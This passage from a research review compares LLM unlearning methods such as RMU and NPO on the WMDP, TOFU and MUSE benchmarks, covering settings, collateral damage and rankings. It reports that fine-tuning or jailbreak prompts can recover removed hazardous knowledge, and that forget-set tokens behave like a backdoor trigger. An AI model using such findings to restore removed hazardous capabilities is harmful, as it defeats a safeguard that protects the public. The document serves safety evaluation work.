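| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

The row for layer 7, the layer used for Zephyr, is the best evidence that the method generalizes. At that layer, with Zephyr's α and β, RMU brought all three models close to chance on biology, lowered their cybersecurity scores to between 25.5% and 26.8%, and lowered their MMLU scores by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Mistral-7B is a weak test, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of it, but Yi-6B and Llama-3-8B come from other developers.

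At layer 8, however, Yi-6B forgot almost nothing, although the method worked at layers 7 and 9. Mistral-7B lost 11 points on MMLU at layer 8, and at layer 11 its score fell to 35.1%, which is close to collapse. Huu-Tien and colleagues write that Adaptive RMU is effective at most layers, but on Llama-3-8B only eight of the 29 layers brought biology accuracy to 36% or below. Scaling the target to the activation therefore solved only part of the problem, and a developer with a new model would still need to try several layers.

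### Re-runs by other groups

Other researchers have mostly run RMU on Llama-3-8B or its chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that an RMU checkpoint of the chat version scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio and 53.3% on tinyMMLU, a sample of 100 MMLU questions. A separate group measured 71.0% and 59.2% for the original model. If the two set-ups are comparable, RMU lowered the biology score almost to chance. The six-point fall in general knowledge could easily be noise, since it was measured on only 100 questions.

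That second group's own RMU run removed almost none of the targeted knowledge. The group replaced the usual biology papers with a forget set called Keyword-Bio. According to the model card for *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the best checkpoint still scored 70.3% on WMDP-Bio, and its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia were all slightly higher than before unlearning. RMU had evidently worked on the same model elsewhere, so the forget set or the settings probably caused this failure, rather than the model.

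*REVS* (2024) also provides evidence on settings. It proposes a different method and uses RMU as a baseline for erasing social security numbers and email addresses. The paper modifies RMU to target a single sensitive token and tunes it separately for each model and dataset, always at layer 7.

| Model | Data to forget | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Social security numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Email addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
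| GPT-J-6B | Social security numbers | 1,000 | 100 |
| GPT-J-6B | Email addresses | 0.161 | 329 |

The chosen values of c differ by a factor of about 6,200. On Llama-3-8B they differ a thousandfold at the same layer, and activation size is very unlikely to vary that much between two kinds of personal data. Adaptive RMU corrects only for activation size, so it would still need tuning for each forget set. Some of the spread may also come from a rough search. *REVS* lists 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 as the values tried for both settings, and neither 0.161 nor 329 is among them.

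Newer papers usually use RMU as a baseline to improve on. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that its method, UUE, got lower WMDP scores than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. RMU's classification changed across four models in Ataee and Triantafillou's more neutral comparison.

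A low WMDP score is also weak evidence that the forgetting will last. Hugging Face's *LLM GAT* page, which hosts 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reports that 16 or fewer fine-tuning steps can undo the best unlearning methods.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Overall MMLU scores hide RMU's most consistent side effect. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a large loss in one or two of them barely changes the average. Li and colleagues also reported four subjects close to the forget topics, with accuracy in percent before and after unlearning:

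| Model | Virology | College biology | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

RMU largely preserved scores in general biology and computer science, but virology scores fell to chance on two of the three models. Computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. The virology and computer security questions are introductory ones that Li and colleagues wanted the model to keep answering, and they say that RMU unlearns too much. The damage was at least local, since scores on WMDP's chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, fell by at most 3.2 points.

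RMU also damaged neighbouring subjects when the forget topic was harmless. When Li and colleagues removed law from Zephyr, accuracy on law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by only 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics by 5.4 points. RMU therefore does much more damage to a neighbouring subject that overlaps closely with the forgotten one.

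Huu-Tien and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of economics, law and physics from Zephyr with Adaptive RMU, using the settings that had worked on WMDP. At layer 7, accuracy on all three subjects fell to about chance, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. No layer brought all three below 30% without lowering the rest of MMLU by at least 13.7 points. So the settings did not transfer to new forget topics, even on the same model.

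An obvious remedy is to add harmless biology and computing texts to the retain set. Li and colleagues released retain sets for this purpose but had not used them. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested this on Zephyr. At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy stayed above 60%, so the model had forgotten very little. At layers 6 and 10 it fell below 30%, but MMLU also fell to about 30%. The forget and retain texts share much of their vocabulary (average single-word overlap was 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity), so the two loss terms pull many of the same activations in opposite directions. Huu-Tien and colleagues did not search for new settings for these retain sets, so a better balance may exist.

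### Garbled output

Multiple-choice scores also don't measure what an RMU model writes when someone asks about a forgotten topic, which is often nonsense. In Li and colleagues' jailbreak test, for example, the unlearned Yi-34B answered a question about how to make influenza more virulent by repeating "A More" line after line.

This follows from the loss. If training succeeds, every token of hazardous text has nearly the same activation, c·u plus a small error, so the later layers receive almost no information about the question. Huu-Tien and colleagues predicted that the model would then generate tokens with low confidence. They had Zephyr write 30 tokens in response to each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest raw score among the candidates for each token. The scores were generally lower after RMU. Gibberish withholds dangerous instructions, but a refusal would be clearer to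 an ordinary user.

The nonsense can also appear in harmless conversations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to an otherwise unrelated question. A history question that mentions a virus might be enough. The paper compares this effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model's training data, because RMU teaches the model to link certain words to the random target wherever they appear. Its analysis finds the same weakness in NPO and related methods. The proposed fix adds a little random noise to activations on retain text during training, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. The paper reports large gains in robustness with no loss of forgetting, but so far these results come only from the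 fix's inventors.

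## Do the same methods come out ahead on every model and benchmark?

No method comes out ahead on every model and benchmark. On two Llama models, RMU was the only method that affected hazardous text more than related harmless text, but with the same settings it left Qwen3-32B almost unchanged. On TOFU, either SimNPO or GradDiff comes first, depending on whether the ranking compares the result with a retrained model. The evidence comes mainly from three studies that each ran or reviewed many methods within one framework.

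### How TRIAGE classifies an update

Ataee and Triantafillou covered the most models. They ran GA, GradDiff, DPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, Adaptive RMU and five less common methods (RSV, ATU, SPUL, Obliviate and LoKU+FILA) on Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. They tested the three smaller models on WMDP, TOFU and both parts of MUSE, but tested Qwen3-32B only on WMDP and MUSE-Books because the rest would have exceeded the computing budget. Every method except SPUL trained LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The original RMU updates the weights of three layers directly.

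Their diagnostic tool, TRIAGE, compares a model before and after unlearning on three kinds of text. On WMDP, the forget text is hazardous biology and cybersecurity material, the adjacent text is harmless material from the same two fields, and the generic text is Wikipedia articles. For each kind, TRIAGE measures how strongly the model's loss depends on each weight:

sensitivity of weight i = average over the texts of (gradient of the loss with respect to weight i)²

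It then measures how far unlearning moved the whole list of sensitivities:

shift = ‖sensitivities before − sensitivities after‖ ÷ ‖sensitivities before‖ × 100%

The three shifts place each run in one of four classes, with the rules applying in this order:

- No-op: every shift is below 1.5%.
- Globally destructive: the generic shift is above 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
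- Partially localized: the forget shift is larger than the adjacent shift.
- Collateral dominant: the adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift.

For example, RMU on Llama-3.1-8B produced shifts of 7.05% on forget text, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on generic text, which makes it partially localized. GA's shifts were 4.17%, 6.86% and 15.26%, so it was globally destructive. Ataee and Triantafillou chose the 0.75 threshold after seeing the results. The exact threshold matters little on WMDP because no run there had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85.

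A shift indicates where a method changed the model, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the method did. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly, rose on forget text by a factor of about 10⁷² under GA and 10⁴ under RMU, even though GA's forget shift was smaller. Ataee and Triantafillou also point out that a large shift does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

### The classes change with the model

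The table gives each method's class on WMDP.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Zephyr-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Localized | Localized | Collateral | No-op |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral | Collateral | Localized | No-op |
| RSV | No-op | No-op | Localized | No-op |
| NPO, SimNPO, DPO | Collateral | Collateral | Collateral | Collateral |
| GA, GradDiff | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive | Collateral |
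| LoKU+FILA | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive | Collateral (without FILA) |
| SPUL | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive |
| Obliviate | No-op | No-op | Collateral | No-op |
| ATU | No-op | No-op | No-op | No-op |

Only five of the twelve methods stayed in the same class on all four models, and RMU fell into three different classes. RMU was partially localized on the Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr, but on both Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr it affected harmless text from the same fields about as much as hazardous text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on hazardous text (the forget shift) was one point larger than the shift on harmless text (the adjacent shift), and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. On Zephyr, the forget and adjacent shifts averaged about 22.1% and 22.6%. The two models differed far more in the size of the shifts, which were over three times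 as large on Zephyr.

RMU's failure on Qwen3-32B is much clearer. No shift exceeded 0.24%, and the forget text hardly became harder to predict. Unsuitable settings probably explain this. Ataee and Triantafillou list one group of settings per method rather than per model. For RMU, these include the c of 6.5 and α of 1,200 that Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr. Li and colleagues needed a c of 300 for Yi-34B, which is about the size of Qwen3-32B. Adaptive RMU, which scales its target to the model's own activations, raised Qwen's perplexity on forget text about a thousandfold, but its largest average shift was only 0.83%. Qwen3-32B was also the only model run with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so it differs from the others in more than size and family.

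Adaptive RMU's classification as good on Zephyr is also doubtful. It shifted the cybersecurity forget text by 2.83% but the biology forget text by only 0.06%, so it barely affected half of its target. On the same model, RSV shifted the forget text by 17.6% and the adjacent text by 17.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The classes also change with the benchmark

NPO and SimNPO look much more precise on MUSE-Books than on WMDP. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO's WMDP shifts were 6.06% on forget text and 12.24% on adjacent text. Its MUSE-Books shifts were 13.29% and 0.03%, and SimNPO's were almost the same, so both methods went from collateral dominant on WMDP to partially localized on MUSE-Books.

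Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the difference to where the knowledge came from. Dangerous and ordinary biology depend on many of the same weights, whereas the novels were added in a recent round of fine-tuning. They also measured how much the texts overlap inside the model by listing the 10,000 weights to which each text is most sensitive. On Llama-3.1-8B, the MUSE-Books adjacent text shared 75% of its list with generic text but only 54% with the novels. Damage to the novels therefore had less opportunity to spread to the adjacent text, so the clean result on MUSE-Books is weaker evidence of precise forgetting than the same result on WMDP would be. The forget shift also covers only about a fifth of the forget text, all from the first novel.

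On MUSE-News, nine of the twelve methods were no-ops on each of the three models tested, and the other three (GA, GradDiff and LoKU+FILA) were globally destructive. On TOFU, nine methods were no-ops on each of Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr, and eleven were no-ops on Llama-3.2-3B. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that undoing a short fine-tuning may require little change to the model, but they concede that a no-op could also be a failure. Failure seems more likely on TOFU, because most of the no-op runs left perplexity within 10% of its original level, whereas a model never trained on the invented authors should have much higher perplexity on the answers about them.

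### What the models could still answer

Ataee and Triantafillou also gave the models multiple-choice questions. The forget questions came from WMDP and the adjacent ones from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security tests. They report relative drops:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before × 100%

For Llama-3.1-8B, the table sets these drops beside the shifts, all in percent.

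| Method | Forget shift | Adjacent shift | Forget accuracy drop | Adjacent accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 11.62 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| GA | 4.17 | 6.86 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| GradDiff | 2.81 | 4.69 | 55.1 | 59.0 |

A drop of about 55% on the forget questions reduces this model to guessing. RMU achieved almost nine tenths of that drop, NPO about half and DPO about a sixth. GA and GradDiff achieved all of it but also ruined the model's answers to adjacent and general questions, so their forget scores reflect collapse. (GA's listed settings include a KL retain term, which makes it closer to GA+KL than to plain gradient ascent.) RMU had the largest gap between forgetting and adjacent damage, but the model still lost over a quarter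 of its accuracy on the adjacent subjects, which fits the damage to virology and computer security that Li and colleagues had seen. A short round of fine-tuning after RMU also brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

Small differences in this table mean little, because the researchers drew only 40 questions from each set. Before unlearning, the model answered 31 of 40 adjacent biology questions correctly (77.5%) and 30 of 40 adjacent cybersecurity questions (75.0%). If there were 80 adjacent questions in all, each one accounts for 1.6 points of relative drop, and NPO's advantage over SimNPO is only four questions.

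TRIAGE's shifts did not predict these results. NPO, SimNPO, DPO and Adaptive RMU all shifted adjacent text more than forget text, yet all four reduced accuracy more on the forget questions than on the adjacent ones. Across the twelve methods, the forget-minus-adjacent gap in shifts was almost uncorrelated with the same gap in accuracy drops (r = −0.13). The classes therefore don't rank the methods by how well they work, but they do identify the extremes. All 13 globally destructive runs on WMDP caused heavy losses of general ability, and 11 of the 12 no-ops changed accuracy by about a point or less.

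Results on the other three models differed widely:

- On Llama-3.2-3B, GA and GradDiff lowered general accuracy from 54.5% to 40.5% and 40.2%, while the other two destructive methods brought it down to guessing.
- On Zephyr-7B, RMU and RSV brought accuracy on the forget questions close to guessing. GA left general accuracy at 26.3%. Obliviate changed every score by less than two points, despite shifts of 6.9% on forget text and 8.9% on adjacent text.
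- On Qwen3-32B, almost nothing worked. Ataee and Triantafillou write that eleven of the twelve runs left WMDP accuracy at or slightly above its original level. That count seems slightly too high, because they also report that Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy from 81.5% to 74.5% and that SPUL caused severe general damage.

On Qwen, NPO and GA met their training objective without producing the forgetting that WMDP measures. After NPO, the model could no longer predict the papers in the forget set (its perplexity on them rose by a factor of about 10⁴⁰), but it answered the WMDP questions as well as before. GA's result was similar.

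### OpenUnlearning: testing the metrics first

Differences in code and scoring make older results hard to compare. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) addressed this with *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library containing nine unlearning methods and 16 evaluation metrics for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. They also released more than 450 checkpoints. Before ranking any methods, they tested 12 of the metrics using Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% forget set.

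They first tested whether a metric can detect that a model has learned the facts. They trained 30 models with the facts and 30 without. Some models in the first group learned the facts from reworded answers or biographies, and some in the second were trained on wrong answers or celebrity biographies, so a metric could not succeed just by recognizing the format. A metric's faithfulness score is its AUC for separating the two groups.

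Next they took about 400 unlearned models, set aside those that had lost too much utility or had not forgotten enough, and put the rest through two stress tests:

- In the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on the forget set for one epoch and did the same with models that had never seen it. If the unlearned model's score rises faster, it probably still had knowledge that the metric had missed, so the metric loses points.
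- In the compression test, they stored the weights in 4 bits. Compression cannot teach a model anything, so a metric loses points if it finds more knowledge afterwards.

All scores run up to 1, and the overall score combines the three tests through harmonic means.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
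| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE (overlap in wording) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength performed best, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to base their comparison on it. ROUGE's low faithfulness is a reason for caution about overlap scores like those in MUSE, although the problem is probably worse on TOFU, where long answers let a model match the wording around a fact without knowing the fact. The membership attack was good at detecting whether a model had learned the facts, but its result often changed after compression. Dorna and colleagues did not test TOFU's forget quality, the p-value used to support many earlier claims for NPO and SimNPO.

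### Two rankings from the same eight methods

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on the same model and forget set, trying up to 27 combinations of settings for each. Of the four methods not yet mentioned, IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to answer "I don't know", AltPO trains it to give plausible but different answers, and UNDIAL trains it to be less confident in the original answer.

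Each method received three scores. The forgetting score combines four metrics, including extraction strength. The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model resembles a retrained one under four membership attacks. The utility score combines TOFU's utility measure with a check for gibberish. The last two columns give the harmonic mean of the scores with and without privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
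|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Including privacy in the ranking moves SimNPO from sixth to first and GradDiff from first to last. The order changes because the retrained model's forgetting score is only 0.31. SimNPO nearly matches it at 0.32, while GradDiff far overshoots it at 0.97, which a membership attack can detect.

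The ranking without privacy is a poor guide for anyone who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, because its formula would give the retrained model a score of about 0.47, below six of the eight methods. The ranking makes more sense for someone who only wants the facts removed, since GradDiff removed nearly all of them and kept 79% of the utility.

SimNPO also won partly because of how the methods were tuned. For each method, Dorna and colleagues picked the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility, leaving out privacy because checking it requires a retrained model. That rule favoured settings that forget as much as possible, but the final ranking penalized methods that had forgotten too much. NPO's selected version scored 0.52 on forgetting, so a milder version might have come much closer to SimNPO on privacy. The gap between SimNPO and RMU is only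 0.01, too small to rank one above the other.

### Written answers instead of multiple choice

*OpenUnlearning* scores written answers on TOFU, while most work on WMDP uses multiple choice. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that multiple choice hides important differences between methods. Their survey of earlier papers found, for example, that the original RMU paper measured forgetting only by multiple choice and the original NPO paper only by written answers. The published results for the two methods therefore could not be compared directly.

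The study sorts twelve methods into three families and focuses on the biology part of WMDP. Divergence-driven methods (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two variants of NPO built to resist relearning) push the model's predictions on forget text away from its original ones. Representation methods (RMU and three relatives) disturb the model's internal activations. Rejection-based methods, such as DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, train the model to decline to answer.

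Fan and colleagues find that divergence-driven methods often make a model forget too much. Its writing breaks down when a question touches the forgotten topic, and its written answers to other questions get worse, even though its MMLU score may hardly drop. Representation methods better preserve the model's ability to write. Multiple-choice tests understate the effect of rejection-based methods, because a model that has learned to refuse in its written answers may still give the correct letter the highest probability. Too much refusal training also makes the model's other answers worse.

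No family of methods was the most robust to every later change. Fan and colleagues found that divergence-driven methods generally held up better against fine-tuning on some of the forget data, and representation methods against fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Methods that resisted fine-tuning on the forget data also tended to resist jailbreaks.

Chongyu Fan also led the papers that introduced SimNPO and one of the two robust NPO variants, so the study is not fully independent. But its criticism of divergence-driven methods is more credible because it counts against the group's own work. Ataee and Triantafillou's perplexity figures also support that criticism. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO raised perplexity on harmless text on adjacent topics by a factor of about 10³⁰, and RMU by about 10². Yet accuracy on multiple-choice questions about adjacent topics fell less with NPO than with RMU. A model that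 assigns such low probability to ordinary biology text is unlikely to write well about biology, regardless of its multiple-choice accuracy.

### Where the rankings agree

The table lists the leading method or family of methods for each measure. "Location of change" means the method changed the model's behavior on forget text more than on adjacent text, without destroying the model.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Measure | Leader |
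|---|---|---|---|
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP | Forget accuracy drop minus adjacent drop | RMU (20.5 points), then NPO (13.0) |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Both Llama models, WMDP | Location of change | RMU |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Zephyr-7B, WMDP | Location of change | RSV and Adaptive RMU, both doubtful |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Qwen3-32B, WMDP | Location of change | None |
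| Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama-3.1-8B, MUSE-Books | Location of change | DPO, NPO and SimNPO, nearly tied |
| Dorna and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU | Forgetting, privacy and utility | SimNPO, closely followed by RMU |
| Dorna and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, TOFU | Forgetting and utility | GradDiff, then AltPO |
| Fan and colleagues | WMDP-Bio | Quality of written answers | Representation methods |
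| Fan and colleagues | WMDP-Bio | Resistance to fine-tuning on forget data | Divergence-driven methods |
| Fan and colleagues | WMDP-Bio | Resistance to unrelated fine-tuning | Representation methods |

The studies agree most about gradient ascent and GradDiff, which forget the most and overshoot the most. The overshooting shows up as collapse on WMDP and as a near-zero privacy score on TOFU. GradDiff ranks first when privacy is left out of the score, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B. There, GradDiff beat NPO on two of the three TOFU splits under a measure that also ignored overshooting.

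RMU has the best overall record. It was the most selective method on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B and nearly tied for first on TOFU, a benchmark it was not designed for. However, its TOFU result came with the lowest utility of the eight methods, and it had no effect on Qwen3-32B.

The evidence that SimNPO improves on NPO is mixed. On WMDP, the two methods fell into the same class on every model and had similar accuracy drops on Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO's large lead on TOFU comes from its privacy score, which depends heavily on how far unlearning had progressed when training stopped.

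None of these comparisons shows whether a method that fails on a new model is unsuitable for it or just poorly tuned. Ataee and Triantafillou covered four models but list only one group of settings per method. Dorna and colleagues searched for good settings, but only on one model, with one billion weights, and one benchmark. RMU's failure on Qwen3-32B is therefore evidence against using Zephyr's settings on that model, and searching for a better value of c could still change the result.

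## How much do hyperparameters, code and random seeds change the outcome?

Settings usually change the outcome more than random seeds do, and sometimes more than the choice of method. For example, Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first of eight methods on TOFU after tuning the settings of each. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran SimNPO on the same size of Llama model and the same forget set, but with the default settings of Dorna and colleagues' code library, and the model forgot very little. It still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 0.84 (standard deviation below 0.01 across five random seeds), compared with 0.12 for a retrained model.

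### What each setting does

The learning rate and the number of training steps determine how far the model moves from its original weights. Moving further usually causes more forgetting and more damage, but not always at the same time. When Wang and colleagues followed gradient ascent (GA) on Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the forget set dropped to zero early, while the loss kept changing. The remaining steps could remove nothing more by that measure, but they could still harm the rest of the model. Stopping earlier therefore improved both forgetting and retention for GA with a KL term. On TOFU's 5% forget set, it lowered extraction strength from 0.10 to 0.02 for the forgotten authors and raised it from 0.72 to 0.79 for the retained ones.

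Extra steps matter less for NPO, because its weight W shrinks as the forget text becomes unlikely. Wang and colleagues found that the average W had dropped almost to zero soon after the first of five epochs, and the model barely changed after that. A high β makes W shrink sooner and can stop the forgetting before it is complete.

The weight on the retain loss, λ, had a larger effect in Wang and colleagues' search. With λ at 1, NPO's extraction strength on the forget set stayed between 0.50 and 0.59 as β rose from 0.1 to 10. With β at 0.5, it fell from 0.61 to 0.04 as λ rose from 1 to 50. They measured these scores after blending each unlearned model with the original to restore its utility. A low λ lets the forget loss damage the model, and repairing the damage brings back much of the knowledge. If λ is too high, the model hardly forgets.

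RMU is similarly sensitive to its coefficient c and its layer, and good values for one model often don't suit another.

### One setting per method can reverse the order

The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on the forget set of TOFU's 5% split, again after blending. Lower is better, and the score before unlearning was 0.77. NPO uses β = 0.5 and a KL retain term.

| λ | GradDiff | GA + KL | NPO + KL |
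|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

GA and NPO use the same retain term here, so their weights (λ) are comparable. GA beats NPO by a wide margin at λ = 10, but NPO beats GA by almost as much at λ = 50. GradDiff is the best of the three at λ = 4 and the worst at λ = 20. Someone who tested all three methods at a single weight could accurately report any of them as the best, depending on the weight they chose.

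Tuning each method separately is fairer, but the result still depends on how the tuning is done. Wang and colleagues chose one weight per method for both of their models and all three forget sets: 2 for GradDiff, 10 for GA with a KL term, and 20 for NPO. With those weights, GA ranks first on this split at 0.10, NPO second at 0.11 and GradDiff last at 0.34. With the best weight for this split alone, NPO would rank first at 0.04, followed by GradDiff at 0.09 and GA at 0.10. The second ranking isn't necessarily more reliable, because the best of eight runs may be partly due to luck.

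Wang and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which flattens the model's predicted probabilities during unlearning to prevent overshooting, but its effects were also mixed. With GA and a KL term on Llama-2-7B, temperature scaling lowered extraction strength from 0.28 to 0.07 on the 10% forget set but raised it from 0.10 to 0.14 on the 5% set. On reworded questions it helped in both cases.

### Comparing forgetting at equal utility

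Blending restores each model's utility to a set target so that the models can be compared on forgetting alone. Wang and colleagues set the target at 95% of the original extraction strength on the retained authors for Phi-1.5 and at 90% for Llama-2-7B.

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on both the forget set and the retain set. Method A lowers the forget score to 0.00 and the retain score to 0.30. Method B lowers the forget score to 0.10 and the retain score to 0.60. Neither method is clearly better, because A removes more of what the model should forget but also more of what it should keep.

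With a 90% target, both models must get back to 0.72 on the retain set, a loss of 0.08. For simplicity, this example assumes that scores change linearly as the weights are mixed. Method A lost 0.50 on the retain set, so its blend can be only 0.08/0.50 = 16% unlearned weights, which gives a forget score of 0.80 − 0.16 × 0.80 = 0.67. Method B lost 0.20, so its blend can be 40% unlearned weights, which gives a forget score of 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.52. B therefore forgets more at equal utility, although A seemed to forget more before blending.

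Real scores don't follow a straight line, so the evaluator has to measure the blended models. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with the 5% forget set. The original model scored 0.77 on the forget set and 0.83 on the retain set.

| Method | Forget, before blending | Retain, before blending | Forget, after blending | Retain, after blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
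| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| GA + KL | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

Before the unlearned models are blended with the original model, NPO forgets the least and the other three methods tie for first. After blending, GA with a KL term and NPO are far ahead, and GA alone is the worst of the six methods that Wang and colleagues tested. Restoring GA's utility required so much of the original model that about nine tenths of the forgotten material came back. With the KL term, GA kept most of its forgetting after blending.

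The models being compared differ somewhat in utility. Three of the four blended models fell short of the 90% target, which is a retain score of at least 0.745. GA kept 94% of the original score and RMU only 86%. The published search procedure may be responsible, because it returns the last mixture it tried even if that mixture missed the target. These differences in utility are too small to explain GA's deficit, but they could affect smaller gaps between methods. When Wang and colleagues varied the target, the order of the methods on this split stayed the same.

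They considered equalizing utility by tuning each method's settings instead of blending, but the models reacted too sharply to small changes, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore utility to the desired level. Blending also needs no further unlearning runs. However, the model tested is then a mixture rather than the one the method produced, and the retain score covers only TOFU's invented authors, not general knowledge.

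### The same name can cover different code

Two implementations of RMU, or of NPO, may minimize different losses. RMU's poor result above may be an example. Li and colleagues multiplied RMU's retain loss by 1,200 on Zephyr-7B. Wang and colleagues' formula for RMU has no such multiplier, and they list only c and the layer as settings they tuned. If their code follows the formula, the retain loss was probably too weak to preserve the model's other abilities, which would explain why RMU scored zero on both sets before blending. Their result would then be evidence about their version of RMU, not the original.

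MUSE's NPO code also departs from the original, and even a small change to NPO's loss can matter. For example, a hypothetical program might average the log-ratio over a text's tokens instead of summing it. If the log-probability of a 100-token text has fallen by 0.2 per token, the sum is −20, and with β = 0.1 the weight W has dropped to 0.24. The average is only −0.2, which gives a W of 0.99. The averaging version would still lower the text's probability almost as strongly as GA, although it would report the same settings as the summing version, including β.

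NPO's result on MUSE-Books changed substantially in a later re-run. In the MUSE paper, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.0 on questions about the novels and 22.8 on utility. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used the shared OpenUnlearning library and got 30.3 and 57.4. Their retrained reference model scored 30.3 and 68.7, so NPO matched it on questions about the novels and came fairly close on utility. NPO still reproduced passages word for word more often than the reference model did (34.2 against 14.5).

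On MUSE-News, by contrast, the two studies roughly agree. The MUSE paper reported 54.6 on the forget questions and 40.5 on utility, and the re-run gave 51.7 and 43.5. The settings may have changed along with the code, so the difference on Books can't be attributed to the loss alone. But the re-run does show that NPO can avoid the near-collapse on Books that the MUSE paper reported.

### Thirty texts can replace six hundred

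The number of training steps can matter more than the number of texts in the forget set. Pal and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn WMDP knowledge using either the standard 600 texts or a random 30 of them (5%). The table shows accuracy in percent, and the ± figures are standard deviations over five random selections.

| Method and topic | WMDP, 600 texts | WMDP, 30 texts | MMLU, 600 texts | MMLU, 30 texts |
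|---|---|---|---|---|
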